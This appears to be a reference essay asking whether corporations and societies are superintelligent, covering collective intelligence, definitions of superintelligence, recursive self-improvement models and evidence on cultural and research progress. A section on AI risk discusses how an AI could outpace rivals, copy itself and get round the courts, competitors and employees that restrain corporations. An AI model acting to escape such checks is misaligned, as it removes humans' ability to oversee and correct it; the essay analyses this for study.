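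The model also leaves out how people in a company improve each other's ideas, as the solvers in Hong and Page's relay did, and can end up with something none of them would have thought of alone. Thousands of Boeing engineers, for example, work together on the design of an airliner, rather than each submitting a complete design for the company to choose from.

A companion page, Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, sets a stricter test. An agent is efficient, relative to people, if nobody can predict which way its estimates will be wrong or think of a better strategy for achieving its aims. Companies fail this test, because a company's share price often jumps when it corrects a mistake that traders had recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive. Markets in heavily traded shares do better, since nobody can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's share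 price over the next month. But no one knows how to get a market to design a nuclear power plant. So an economy comes closest to this standard in pricing, which is a small part of what a superintelligence would have to do.

### Kasparov against the world

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky and Miles both cite this as evidence that adding people doesn't produce superhuman strategy.

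The team played better than its loss suggests. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that voted online. Kasparov's opponents had a forum and four young advisers. One adviser, the fifteen-year-old American Irina Krush, collected everyone's analysis in one place, including suggestions from much stronger players. The team adopted her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Her tenth move had never appeared in a recorded game, and Kasparov later said that he had spent more time analysing this game than any other. Computer analysis has since shown that the position after fifty moves was a draw with best play. The team made the losing mistake on move 54, when it again followed Krush although another adviser had recommended a move that would have held the draw.

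So the team played far better than its average member and quite possibly better than Krush would have alone, as the strict test of collective intelligence requires. A superintelligence would also have to play better than the best human, and the team of fifty thousand didn't, even though it was well organised. One game is weak evidence, especially since Kasparov was reading the team's forum while he played. But the contrast with Karpov's easy win suggests that a group's organisation matters more than its size.

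### Making a vaccine or a chip

Industry offers stronger evidence that firms and economies are already superintelligent. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and by December British regulators had authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. No individual could have designed the vaccine, manufactured it and tested it on about 44,000 volunteers. Making advanced computer chips is at least as far beyond one person's ability. The machines that print the finest circuits produce the light they need by firing lasers at some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and different specialised companies supply the lasers, mirrors and other parts.

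Sceptics accept such cases. AISafety.info says corporations can do work far beyond any individual if it can be split into many parallel pieces, each small enough for one person. Much of this work isn't thinking. For example, the vaccine's developers also needed factories, nurses and enough time for some of the volunteers to catch the disease.

But somebody first has to work out how to divide the problem. Prony's assistants could fill in his tables only because a few mathematicians had reduced the problem to simple sums. Nobody knew how to do the same for general relativity, so ten thousand physicists could not have shared out the work. What a group can achieve therefore depends a good deal on the few people who discover such divisions, though everyone else can use them afterward.

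The vaccine trial also shows a way round the difficulty of recognising good ideas, which is to test them. About half of the volunteers received a placebo. Of the first 170 to fall ill with the disease, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. The doctors didn't need to know in advance that the vaccine would work. A company that can run such a test can adopt an idea its managers would never have picked on their own judgment. Miles has a point that tests can be expensive, and many strategic decisions, such as a merger, can't be put to a trial.

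### When tools count

In 1997, two years before his game against the world, Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, 3½ to 2½. None of the engineers who built the machine could have beaten him. Whether IBM was better at chess than Kasparov depends on whether the machine's ability counts as the company's.

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes tasks it can do by first creating another system. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. Beating Kasparov was only within IBM's indirect reach, because IBM had to build Deep Blue to do it.

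A reader of the AISafety.info article replied that organising ordinary minds cleverly enough might produce quality or even speed superintelligence. The reader seems to be right about quality, since people could in principle carry out a program's instructions by hand. But they would be far slower than the machine. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If 50,000 people each examined one position a minute, which is a generous assumption, each move would take them 500 days without sleep. The crowd would play better chess than any of its members, but a 40-move game would take it about 55 years.

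If humanity's intelligence includes what it could do with any tool it might eventually build, then people could never build a machine more intelligent than humanity, because humanity would already get credit for whatever the machine could do. Excluding all tools is just as odd, because it would mean judging Einstein by what he could do without pencil and paper.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. Miles instead assumes that corporations don't use AI, since otherwise the comparison becomes circular.

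Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the technology instead. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single task with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. It should also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the AI would have to do better within one year. It must do this on virtually all tasks that people care about, so a program that only plays Go doesn't count. The group may include anyone alive and may leave a task to its best individual if that works better. For example, it could let Kasparov solve a chess problem alone instead of voting on the answer.

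No existing firm is superintelligent by this definition. The imaginary group is about as big as a large corporation, but its people are more capable and better coordinated. A real company could outperform it only by using technology invented since 2010, and would have to outperform it at nearly everything. The world economy has vastly more people, but it doesn't direct them all to one task, and having more people doesn't by itself help much with the kind of task Kasparov was good at.

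Fixing the date doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues note that their experts couldn't first build a superintelligence to do the task, but the definition allows them to build lesser tools. In 2010 no program could beat a top Go professional without a head start, and six years later AlphaGo could. No one knows whether 30,000 experts with the computers of 2010 could have written a program as good within ten years.

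Genewein and colleagues also consider calling an AI superintelligent once it does almost as well alone as it does with a large group of people. In chess, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone for some years after 1997, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human help. This definition needs no cut-off date, because the people get to use the AI itself. They decide against it because it sets the bar even higher and wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete, when an AI would still need people to use it for things they find worthwhile.

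Other definitions compare a system with individuals. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compares it with the best human brains, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) requires abilities that surpass human beings in virtually all domains. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by contrast, requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise. "Virtually all domains" rules out firms even when the comparison is with a single person, because in some domains a group does no better than its best member. For example, a publisher can hire a great novelist, but it can't get a better novel by assigning the chapters to forty of them.

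### What each side infers about AI risk

People who call corporations superintelligent draw different lessons from the comparison. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and need much tighter control. Others find the comparison reassuring. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but also a great force for good, and expects the future with intelligent machines to be very different from the nightmare in films. Miles describes a third group, who think that society has learned to control corporations and could use what it learned to control AI.

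The comparison has also been used against a common argument that AI is dangerous, which holds that agents more capable than people, with goals that differ from ours, would probably be disastrous. AI Impacts, a research group, has objected that this argument also appears to apply to corporations. Corporations haven't wiped out humanity, so either the argument is wrong or corporations differ from dangerous AI in some way that matters.

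Yudkowsky thinks corporations differ from AI in several ways. Corporations consist of people, most of whom would object to a plan to kill everyone, including themselves, and their managers can go to prison. They deal with rivals, trading partners and governments whose members think as fast as their own. They also can't redesign the human brains that do their thinking. An AI might think much faster than people, run as many perfectly cooperative copies of itself as its computers allow, improve its own programming and pull far ahead of its rivals. Miles adds that corporations react so slowly that even governments can sometimes keep up with them.

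This answers the objection well, but it makes the original argument harder to prove. Saying that AI will be smarter than people and have different goals is no longer enough, because that is roughly true of some corporations on some tasks. Anyone who predicts disaster has to show that AI will also have the other features on Yudkowsky's list. Some are fairly safe to assume, such as the ability to be copied, which all software has. Others, such as a decisive lead over every rival, need separate evidence.

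The optimists' version has a different weakness. Human organisations haven't always been so harmless. The East India Company conquered much of India with a private army, and states have killed many millions of people. Where organisations do behave tolerably, much of the reason seems to be courts, competitors and employees who refuse to take part in abuses. An AI much more capable than a corporation might get round all three.

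A commenter on Arbital's efficiency page objected that a system can pose safety problems before it is smarter than people in every way, so it hardly matters for safety whether corporations meet the full definition of superintelligence. The commenter also thought that people reason better about AI when they picture an idealised corporation instead of an idealised human, and that many ways of aligning an AI's aims with ours would work for organisations too. A reply defended the stricter standard because it distinguishes important superintelligences from much weaker things like corporations. The commenter seems right that the comparison can be useful without being exact, as long as nobody takes the safety record of companies as evidence about AI.

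That record may not even be a good guide to future companies. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, considers what happens when businesses automate the corporations themselves as well as their workers. It compares the result to a strategy game in which players gather resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory that yields more resources, and so on forever. Weyl has a similar worry. He says that digital systems become dangerous if designers separate them from people, because they lose the feedback that keeps them stable. A tobacco company run entirely by AI could have the same charter and shareholders as before, but no employee who might leak a document or refuse an order.

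## What it means for a collective to improve itself

A firm that is not superintelligent today might become so by improving itself. The classic argument that a machine could do this comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good implicitly assumes this step can be repeated, with each machine designing a better one. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

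Good compared his machine with individual people, but advanced chips are the work of companies with thousands of specialists. A machine could therefore design better than any single engineer but worse than a company of engineers. Such companies already use each generation of computers to design the next, yet their own intelligence hasn't exploded. A defender of Good could reply that no company surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Still, being better than people at design is clearly not enough for an intelligence explosion. It also matters how much each improvement helps to make the next one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats Good's process this way, as a kind of reinvestment with cognitive returns.

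### Which self improves

Suppose the port where the grain company loads its ships installs a faster crane, so that loading takes two days instead of three. The company now carries more grain, but the port made the improvement. If we count the company and the port as one system, that system improved itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls this choice the system boundary and keeps it fixed during any comparison. Otherwise anyone could count an outside improvement as self-improvement by redrawing the boundary afterwards.

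AI raises the same problem. When programmers use a language model to write code for its successor, the model alone doesn't make the successor, but the company does if we count the programmers and the model as part of it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the boundary this widely by modeling a whole research system, which may include people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, while others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include a hammer used to forge a better hammer.

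Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean only that the process of improvement acts on itself, and they would accept "recursive auto-improvement" as another name. A group therefore doesn't have to be an agent to improve itself. A market has no aims of its own, but it improves itself in this sense if its traders spend their profits on a better exchange.

### Four sources of gain

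If the grain company carries more grain than it did ten years ago, there are four possible reasons. It may have more members. Its members may be more capable, because it trained them or hired better ones. It may have more stored knowledge, such as harbour charts and records of freight rates. Or it may have better rules, such as having a committee of three, rather than a single manager, judge new routes.

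If the company doubles its fleet and staff and carries twice as much grain, it has grown but hasn't become any cleverer. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes a similar distinction for a society of software agents that build the next generation of agents. He calls a rapid increase in computing resources a speed explosion, and a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level an intelligence explosion. The society could get its computing resources by expanding outward, turning more matter into computers of the same efficiency, or inward, turning a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. Hutter also asks whether the agents would notice if everything around them sped up equally. A company whose staff, ships and customers all became twice as fast would make the same decisions in half the time.

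The other sources are harder to classify because a company can buy them too. If it hires the best captains away from a rival, it gets better while the industry as a whole stays the same. Stored knowledge saves effort later but takes effort to acquire. Sunehag's example is a chess endgame table, which lists the result of every position with only a few pieces left. Looking up a position takes almost no work, but building the table took an enormous amount of computation.

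Better rules come closest to a pure gain, since they let a group do more with the same people and knowledge, but they also take effort to find. Sunehag imagines ten workers and ten roles, with exactly one suitable worker for each role. If the group can only find the matches by trying one worker in one role at a time, this can take 45 trials. After that, the group can meet any request at once.

Whether these gains count as gains in intelligence depends on which of the three meanings of the word one has in mind.

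| Source of gain | Performance over many tasks | Information processing | Unified agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More members | Often a higher score, but growth once effort counts | A gain almost by definition | No gain, and often a loss |
| Abler members | A gain, if the rules let the group use their ability | A gain, if they can handle more information | No gain |
| More stored knowledge | A gain, if it saves work on many tasks | A gain, if members use it | Some gain, since records help a group keep its commitments |
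| Better rules | A gain with the same members | Possibly no gain, since good rules can make messages unnecessary | The main source of gain |

The performance column leaves out a disagreement about whether intelligence depends on how much computation a system uses. Legg and Hutter's measure ignores computation, so a group that scores higher because it has doubled in size is more intelligent by their definition. Sunehag instead compares what systems can achieve with the same amount of work and the same information, which he calls their grasp. A chess novice, for example, may need long calculation to understand a position that an expert understands almost immediately. A system with little grasp can still succeed by doing much more work, which Sunehag calls grind. His approach is more useful here, because otherwise any system that can buy more computers would count as able to improve itself.

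### Improving the improving

In *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, divided what organisations do into three activities. Activity A is the organisation's ordinary work, activity B improves how it does A, and activity C improves how it does B. He thought that C was the most important kind of improvement and that organisations neglected it. For the grain company, A is carrying grain. B might be a team that looks for quicker ways to load a ship. C might be building a simulation in which this team can test an idea within a week, instead of waiting for the next harvest.

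Say loading takes 72 hours, and the team finds one improvement a year that cuts the time by 5%. After ten years, loading takes about 43 hours. If the simulation instead lets the team find two a year, loading takes about 26 hours after ten years. The company has become better at improving, but its pace of improvement has risen only once.

The pace can keep rising only if the improvements help with further improvement. Quicker loading mostly doesn't do this, although the money it saves could pay for a larger team. A good simulation might, if the team can use it to design a better one. Engelbart looked for cases like this and called the strategy bootstrapping. His laboratory built computer tools for working in groups, then used them to build its next tools. He also wanted organisations to share the work of activity C, since even competitors could benefit from knowing how to improve.

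### Genetic, memetic and cooperative improvement

Engelbart sorts activities by how far they are from ordinary work. Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement by what changes, and they take the names of their categories from human evolution.

Genetic improvement changes the instructions for building a system, such as a person's genes or an AI's code and hardware designs. In neural architecture search, for example, a program looks for better designs for neural networks. Human genes change slowly, whereas AI systems can quickly alter their own code, so Genewein and colleagues think genetic improvement could matter much more for AI than it has for people since our species appeared.

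Memetic improvement adds products of past thinking that can save effort later, such as textbooks and encyclopedias. The program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same. A language model that learns from an earlier model's worked solutions also improves this way.

Cooperative improvement comes from dividing labour and reinvesting the resources this saves. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food, even with every relevant scientific text at hand. Similarly, an AI group might divide its work between agents that write programs and agents that test them, then use the computation this saves to add more specialists. This reinvestment makes the process recursive. A group that only grows, on a fixed budget, eventually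 uses more and more of that budget for coordination.

These three kinds of improvement correspond roughly to more capable members, more stored knowledge and better rules, though better rules often also free up resources for more members. The claim that AI will advance by forming societies depends most on cooperative improvement, but there is little evidence of this in AI. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether cooperative improvement will play a major part in AI. They say that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, because the specialists are one general model with different instructions, and that such groups often gain efficiency by working in parallel instead.

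### When growth speeds up

Even a system that keeps reinvesting can slow down, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. Economists have a simple model of this. Let A be the system's capability and S the research effort that goes into raising it. Then

growth rate of A = k × S^a × A^(−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With a = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52%. The exponent b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as capability rises.

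Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that A is how efficiently it uses them. An AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research, so S is proportional to A. This leaves

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

The growth rate therefore rises with capability only if a is greater than b. If a and b are equal, growth is exponential, and if a is smaller, the growth rate gradually falls. The table shows two cases with a = 0.6.

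| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of each doubling of A on the growth rate | Rises by about 7% | Falls by about 13% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | Twice as high | A quarter as high |
| Time for the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year | About 6 months | About 3.5 years |

In the case with b = 0.5, the doublings shorten so steadily that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The growth model would stop being accurate before then, but it might describe a great deal of progress first. He also stresses that each cycle of the loop takes time. An AI company has to train a new AI model before that model can help with research, and capability can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless that delay shrinks towards zero.

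Good's conclusion therefore requires more than a machine that can design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against him, and add that progress can also stall for lack of another input, such as data or computers for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power. The two replace each other fairly easily in one version of its model, but not in another that accounts for the size of frontier experiments. If the second version is right, a thousand times as many AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers, and S would rise much less than A.

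Growth can also speed up only temporarily, since either exponent can change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only a sustained rise in the growth rate as an explosion. Past progress doesn't show what would happen if AI improved itself on a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. But people did much of the research, and the stock of computers kept growing.

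A rise in A in this model isn't necessarily a rise in intelligence. Ord points out that a more efficient system can do the work of more researchers without any of them becoming cleverer, so he would call the result a labour explosion. The effect is like adding members to the collective without adding computers. He considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

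The assumption that S keeps pace with A fits a firm less well. Getting twice as good at carrying grain doesn't make the grain company twice as good at finding new methods. It gives the company more money, which its directors may prefer to pay out to shareholders.

### Four conditions for self-improvement

The following four conditions for genuine self-improvement are this reference's own, although they draw on Sunehag's work.

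1. The gain survives an equal-compute comparison. The new system must do better than the old one would with the same amount of computation or, for people, the same hours of work.
2. The system made the change itself.
3. The gain lasts and carries over to new tasks.
4. The gain makes the next one easier than it would otherwise have been.

A group can be worth having just because it is quick, since no one person can put nine hundred people's working hours into one day. One might therefore object that an equal-compute comparison, which asks what one person would do with those hours, ignores what groups are for. But a system that gets quicker only by using more resources has grown rather than improved itself, and it will stop getting quicker when its resources stop increasing.

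A small example of Sunehag's shows why a changed system has to be compared with the old one. Two programs each hold a 0 or a 1 and must report whether they hold different digits. Without roles, both send their digit and both report, which takes 18 operations. If one always sends and the other always reports, it takes 13. Agreeing on these roles takes three extra operations once and saves five on every later task, so the pair has improved itself. A single program that holds both digits needs only five operations, so it would become less efficient if it split itself into a pair, even one with agreed roles. The split could still be worthwhile if the digits were in different places and one program couldn't access both.

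To have made the change itself, a system must have contributed to it, but need not have acted alone. Requiring it to act alone could rule out every system, since AI depends on people who build chips, and a shipping company depends on banks, ports and shipyards. Sunehag checks for a contribution by varying some part of the old system and seeing whether this changes how the new one gets made. For example, the shipping company contributed to a port's new crane if its loading team designed the crane, but not if the port would have installed it whatever the company did. Contributions come in degrees, so a useful answer also includes the share of the work that came from inside the system's boundary.

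A gain in a collective's intelligence must carry over to new tasks, because intelligence in the performance sense covers a wide range of tasks. A company that gets much better only at shipping grain has improved, but it does not meet this requirement. The requirement also excludes gains that come from knowing the test. Sunehag describes a program that passes every test because it stores the right answers to the test inputs, but gives wrong answers on other inputs.

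A gain should also outlast the people who made it. If the grain company's forecasts get worse when its best forecaster retires, the company had an abler member for a time but never learned her method. A lasting gain may still need upkeep. If four of Sunehag's ten workers leave and are replaced by people who can fill the four free roles, finding out who suits which role can take another six trials.

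Sunehag would probably find the last condition too weak. For him, recursive self-improvement requires the new system to make a further improvement of comparable size with less work than the old system needed for its own. In the growth model with a fixed stock of computers, each doubling must therefore take less computation than the one before, which happens only if a is greater than b. This standard is sensible for predicting an explosion, but it combines how good a system has become at improving itself with how hard the remaining improvements are. A research group that became twice as good at solving problems while the problems became three times as hard would fail Sunehag's test. Much of human science might fail it too, since research productivity has fallen in many fields.

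The weaker condition separates the two, because it requires the new system to need less work than the old one to solve the same next problem. A company that buys faster ships doesn't meet this condition if the ships don't help anyone find further improvements. In the growth model with a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the system does meet it. Its growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling of capability, but would fall by 43% if the gains in capability didn't increase its research.

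## Whether human societies have improved their own intelligence

Human societies are much older than AI, so they offer a far longer record of possible self-improvement. People today can cure infections, predict eclipses and fly, none of which people could do 20,000 years ago, although their brains were about as large as ours. Part of the reason is that the population has grown from a few million to over eight billion. It is harder to tell whether societies have also become better at solving problems with the same number of people and hours of work.

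### How culture accumulates

Tomasello's term for how human techniques build up is the "cultural ratchet", after a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but not slip back. Someone invents a tool, others copy it accurately enough to preserve it, and someone later improves it. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but their techniques seem to build up very little. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast dug up stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts with stones.

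Better numerals are a good example of the ratchet. A European clerk in the year 1100 needed a counting board to multiply 47 by 86, because Roman numerals are nearly useless for written multiplication. Later clerks learned Indian numerals, which reached Europe through the Arab world, and could do the same calculation in a minute with pen and paper. They got more done in an hour with the same innate ability. The new numerals also made further improvements easier, such as the logarithm tables that Prony's assistants filled in.

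The ratchet can also slip. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) models a group of N people in which each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for more difficult skills. Copies also vary, by an amount β, so a few people do better than the person they copied. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. Henrich's result is

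change in average skill per generation = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill therefore rises only if N is large enough. The group needs about 615 people if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if α is eight times β. A smaller group gradually loses the skill until what remains is simple enough for the group to maintain.

Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their technology. Rising seas separated Tasmania from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people living there had a very simple set of tools. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but later stopped doing both.

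Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna generalised the idea in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). They argue that inventions come mostly from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, and much less from lone geniuses. On their account, a society innovates faster when it has more people in touch with each other, and when those people pass on knowledge accurately and try different things.

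### Islands, experiments and population growth

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether population size matters for technology in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten island societies used around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, Tonga had 17,500 people and 55 kinds, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. A line fitted to all ten societies gives about 20% more kinds of tool for each doubling of the population. Four of the five societies in frequent contact with others are above this line, but only one of the five more isolated ones is. Ten is a small sample, though, and some societies fit the line badly. Yap had 43 kinds of tool with fewer than 5,000 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with 8,000.

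Experiments can rule out differences between islands, such as how many fish there are to catch. In *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads and fishing nets and could learn from each other's attempts. Larger groups lost less of the knowledge they started with, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

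In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd kept the number of people the same and varied only who could learn from whom. Groups of six looked for a remedy against a virtual virus, and the best remedies combined progress made along different lines. In some groups, everyone could see everyone's work, so they all copied the most successful player and followed the same line. Other groups were split into two subgroups of three with only occasional contact. These groups kept more variety and found complex remedies that no fully connected group found. This is better evidence of improvement than any comparison of large groups with small ones, because the extra progress came from how people were connected, not from extra people. However, the games lasted hours rather than centuries, and the experimenters chose a problem in which combining different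 ideas helps.

In the 1820s, an epidemic created something close to a natural experiment among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland by killing many of the older people who knew how to make things. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s and taught them again. The survivors had needed these things and had seen them in use, but that was not enough for them to reinvent them.

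Michael Kremer looked for the effect of numbers across all of human history in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so that technology grows faster when there are more people. Suppose also that population grows until it reaches the limit of what technology can feed. It then follows that

growth rate of population = constant × population

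so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer found that this fits estimates of world population fairly well from a million years ago until the 1960s. Growth has since slowed from about 2% a year to below 1%, as people who got richer had fewer children.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, which had the most land and people to start with, had about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had 0.36 and Australia had 0.026. Kremer expected this order, but the comparison covers only a few regions, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could farm. His estimate for Tasmania is too rough to show whether it was more or less densely populated than Australia. Even if Kremer is right, much of the acceleration came from having more inventors, which is growth rather than an improvement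 in what each inventor could do.

### The case against population size

Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues reject the whole approach in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016). They object that models like Henrich's assume people learn from the best person in a large group, whereas people in small traditional societies learn many skills mainly from their parents. If a girl learns to weave only from her mother, the number of other weavers matters much less. They also cite studies of hunter-gatherers in which the number and complexity of tools depended on the climate and the risk of going hungry, not on population. Estimates of prehistoric populations are also very uncertain. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up fishing because hunting seals and getting other food was a better use of their time.

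Henrich and eight colleagues replied in *Understanding Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2016) that the models don't depend on everyone copying the single best person, and that what matters is how many people share information. Hunter-gatherers often learn from neighbouring groups, so the size of one group can be a poor measure of how many people share information. Henrich and his colleagues also pointed to the experiments, which don't rely on guesses about prehistory.

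The reply about information is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody knows how many people exchanged ideas 30,000 years ago. The experiments show that population size and connections can matter, and evidence from the Pacific islands suggests that they sometimes have. But neither shows that population explains any particular change in prehistory, and Vaesen and colleagues seem to be right about that.

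### How much effort progress takes

Records from the last century are much better, and they include how much research people did. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses them to measure research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers.

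Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This pace stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to achieve it as in 1971. The figure depends on whose research is counted. The narrowest count of the whole industry gives 8, and a broad one gives 26. The version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 still gives more than 18.

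In the American economy, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed. Research on corn yields and heart disease deaths shows a similar pattern, as does research at most of the firms in the study. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up using the same method found the same decline outside the United States.

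Bloom and colleagues also estimate how quickly improvements get harder to find, the quantity b in the condition for accelerating growth. Their estimate is only 0.2 for chips but 3.4 for the economy. Progress in chips would have sped up enormously if research effort had risen as fast as the number of transistors, but effort rose only 18-fold while the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much of the work of designing the next one, so the feedback from better chips to chip research was weak even in the industry where one might most expect it to be strong.

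Economists disagree about what the decline in research productivity means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Going from 32 million to 64 million times the original transistor density adds far more transistors than the first doubling did, so it shouldn't be surprising that it takes more people. Measured by transistors added per researcher instead of percentage growth, research productivity has risen more than 100,000-fold. As the OECD explains, much of the dispute is about which of these measures shows whether ideas are getting harder to find.

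Recent work also questions whether ideas are the problem. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that a firm's patents are about as closely linked to its growth as before. The growth that patents don't explain has declined. The paper's 2025 version, which followed the patents of all American firms over 46 years, also found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, which makes it less likely that firms are just patenting more trivial inventions. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay for general readers, suggests that ideas might instead be harder to sell.

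Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, give a partial explanation for the long-run decline in research productivity, one that fits the collective brain. As inventors spread out into more distant specialities, their inventions become more valuable but harder for others to absorb. In the paper's model, this accounts for about 40% of the decline. If that is right, a good part of the decline comes from how researchers are placed relative to each other, which better institutions might be able to change.

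None of this shows that societies have become worse at research. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* points out that ideas can get harder to find while people get better at finding them, and that the pace of progress depends on both. Testing whether people have got better requires comparing problems of similar difficulty. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and scientists took about two years to find the virus that causes it. When people in Wuhan fell ill with an unknown pneumonia in December 2019, scientists published the genome of the virus within weeks. The comparison isn't perfect, because HIV was harder to find, partly because people fall ill years after they catch it. But in both cases scientists had to find an answer that nobody yet knew, and sequencing a genome now takes a tiny fraction of the labour it took in 1981. So at least some of the improvement applies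 to new problems and would still appear in a comparison at equal effort.

### Chollet, Benthall and Yudkowsky

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation's books, tools and science, and only to a small extent in individual brains. Civilisation has long been improving itself, he says, but its progress has been roughly linear because bottlenecks build up as fast as abilities do. For example, researchers need ever longer training and specialise ever more narrowly. He expects AI systems to contribute to this process as earlier tools did, without causing an intelligence explosion.

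Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He grants that civilisation improves itself, if that means only that its progress contains some positive feedback. A nuclear bomb also contains positive feedback, and it is dangerous because the feedback runs so fast. So even if Chollet is right that civilisation improves itself, as numerals and genome sequencing suggest, his argument depends on how fast it does so and on whether AI would be subject to the same limits.

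The claim of linear progress is the weakest part of Chollet's case. Yudkowsky says a graph of world output refutes it. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, output grew by about 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by over 3% a year between 1973 and 2003. At the first rate it doubles in about two centuries, and at the second in 22 years. But output isn't the same as problem-solving ability, and part of the increase is due to population growth. Chollet's evidence is that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, though he blames bureaucracy. No one has a unit for measuring progress in physics, so such judgments are hard to check. Progress can also be exponential by one measure and linear by another. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper against the idea of an intelligence explosion cites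 research in which exponentially better hardware produced only linear gains.

Progress has clearly sped up over thousands of years, but it mostly hasn't over the last fifty, even though research effort has risen enormously. We can't determine from this record alone which period is the better guide to the next fifty years.

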